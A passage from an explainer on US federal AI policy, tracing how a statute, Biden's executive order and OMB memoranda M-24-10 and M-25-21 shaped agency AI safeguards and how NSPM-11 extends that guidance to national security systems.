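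Marda's fear proved partly right, because the law did not stop OMB from dropping the notices of adverse decisions and the comparisons between demographic groups.

The law did not produce strong safeguards by itself either. OMB issued M-24-10 in March 2024, more than three years after Trump signed the law but only five months after Biden's order called for the memorandum. An earlier OMB memorandum had even less effect. It told agencies in 2020 to describe their legal powers to regulate AI, but most failed to do so, according to the Center for American Progress' *The White House Chapter*. Civil-rights advocates therefore needed both the order, which got detailed safeguards written, and the law, which made it harder for Trump to drop the guidance altogether.

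M-25-21 may now matter beyond the civilian agencies OMB wrote it for, because NSPM-11 uses it as a model for national security systems. If OMB weakens the guidance again, officials will have less reason to keep strong safeguards in military and intelligence AI.

The reporting duty had no comparable law behind it. An April 2024 RAND paper, which Cruz quoted in his letter, warned that a new president could overturn the order and recommended that Congress consider something more permanent, but Congress did not act.
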